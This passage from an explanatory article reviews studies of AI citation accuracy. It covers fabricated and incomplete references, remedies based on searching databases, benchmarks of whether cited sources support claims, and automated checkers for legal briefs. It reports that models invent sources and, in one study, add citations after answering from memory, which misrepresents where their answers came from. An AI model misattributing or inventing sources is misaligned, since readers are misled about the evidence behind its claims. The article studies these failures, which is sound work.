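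These small error rates add up because a reference has up to nine details. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. This figure overstates accuracy, because the researchers checked only the first author's surname. When they required every author's surname to be correct, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

Even with search, the models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, compared with 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. That probably explains part of the gap, but new papers may also be harder to find. Gemini, which seemed to have the best search, got 83.4% right for the recent papers.

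Rao and Callison-Burch tested one remedy by building a program that fetches a paper's official record and having the models correct their references against it in a separate step. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model searched either the web or DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In one version of the DBLP test, the model wrote the reference itself. In the other, it only chose the paper, and the software copied the reference directly from the database into a file.

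| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in every detail | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| A different paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one, for example turning the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad into "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying from the database prevented such errors but hardly changed how often the model chose the wrong paper. Szeider attributes the wrong choices to the vague descriptions, and a user could often prevent them by answering a follow-up question. But an automatic check that a reference exists will not catch them, because the wrong paper also exists.

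Both remedies had an advantage in these tests. Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP and used its records as the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch collected much of their answer key with their own program. Gains will probably be smaller in fields with less complete databases.

### Whether the sources support the claims

A working link to a real page can still be poor evidence. Rao and colleagues summarize two tests of this. Using their DRBench benchmark, Du and colleagues (2025) found that 78% to 94% of citations supported the statements attached to them, depending on the system. On DRACO, a newer benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2026), the best research system scored 65% for citation quality. That score may measure more than whether citations support the statements, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

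On DRBench, about 6% to 22% of citations failed to support their claims, and 3% to 13% of the web addresses were made up. The two analyses did not cover all the same systems, and Du and colleagues' measure assumes that the cited page can be opened. Even so, misattributed claims seem to be at least as common as fabricated sources in reports written with a search tool.

Searching therefore appears to change the typical error, though not in every system. Without a search, the models in Topaz and colleagues' experiment invented more than half of the references they gave. With a search, recent models seldom invent the details of a paper that the user has named, and their remaining mistakes are mostly omissions, wrong papers and claims that the source doesn't support. But at least a third of GPT-4o's references were fake even with a search. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving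 the same models the same questions with and without search and sorting all the errors by type.

A source may also support an answer without having been used to write it. Wallat and colleagues (2024), according to the same summary, found that up to 57% of citations in answers with retrieved documents were added afterwards, meaning the model answered from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. Amani and colleagues' finding of unsupported claims in answers written with search is consistent with this. Some answers with citations added afterwards are correct, but the citations misrepresent where the answers came from.

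### Automated checking of court citations

A program that reads the finished text doesn't depend on how the author produced it. Law is a good place to test one, because a legal citation names a case, a volume and often an exact page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, did so at Princeton. (Patty Liu, the lead author, is not the Liu behind OLMoTrace.)

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of court decisions written by language models, most of which were wrong. The checkers could look up cases in the free database CourtListener, read the opinions and search the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows recall, the share of errors that each checker found.

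| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and volume belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

(Claude ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the other two in software from the researchers, so the differences don't come from the models alone.)

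Checkers found fabricated cases most easily because a database lookup is usually enough. Catching misattributed claims requires reading and understanding the opinion. Page numbers were hardest because free copies of opinions often leave them out, and the commercial databases that have them charge for access. GPT-5's result for page numbers also seems unstable, since an earlier blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, put it at 18.2%.

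GPT-5 found 84.4% of all errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained errors. Real filings would probably contain fewer, so a larger share of the flags would be false. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not match their names. If the checkers wrongly flagged correct citations as often as in the benchmark, roughly one in seven of GPT-5's flags on such documents would be right, and about half of Claude's, so a clerk would still have to look up every flagged citation.

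Many false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database. The test contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found there. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 used other sources, such as another opinion that cited the same case, to confirm 40 of the citations it did not flag.

The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. But the planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those in real filings, and the excerpts were short. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts.

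### Where matching to a database stops working

Checking citations against a database is reliable only if the database covers nearly everything that could be cited. Canada has a free national database of court decisions, so a tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant that a simple search would show whether a case exists. Forum threads have no such index, so a checker that treats every missing thread as a fabrication will wrongly flag real ones, the same mistake Gemini made with CourtListener.

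Even if a checker finds the thread, they need its full text to verify a claim about one comment, and a web archive may have saved only the first page of the discussion.

Statistics cause a different problem, because a chatbot can attach a real number to the wrong thing, for example by giving Edinburgh Castle's visitor count as the whole city's. To catch such errors, a program would have to compare the place, year, population and definition as well as the number.

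There is no published figure against which to check the claim that 62% of commenters regretted buying an espresso machine. A language model with the full discussion could count the comments quickly, but two models might classify the lukewarm comments differently and get different percentages.
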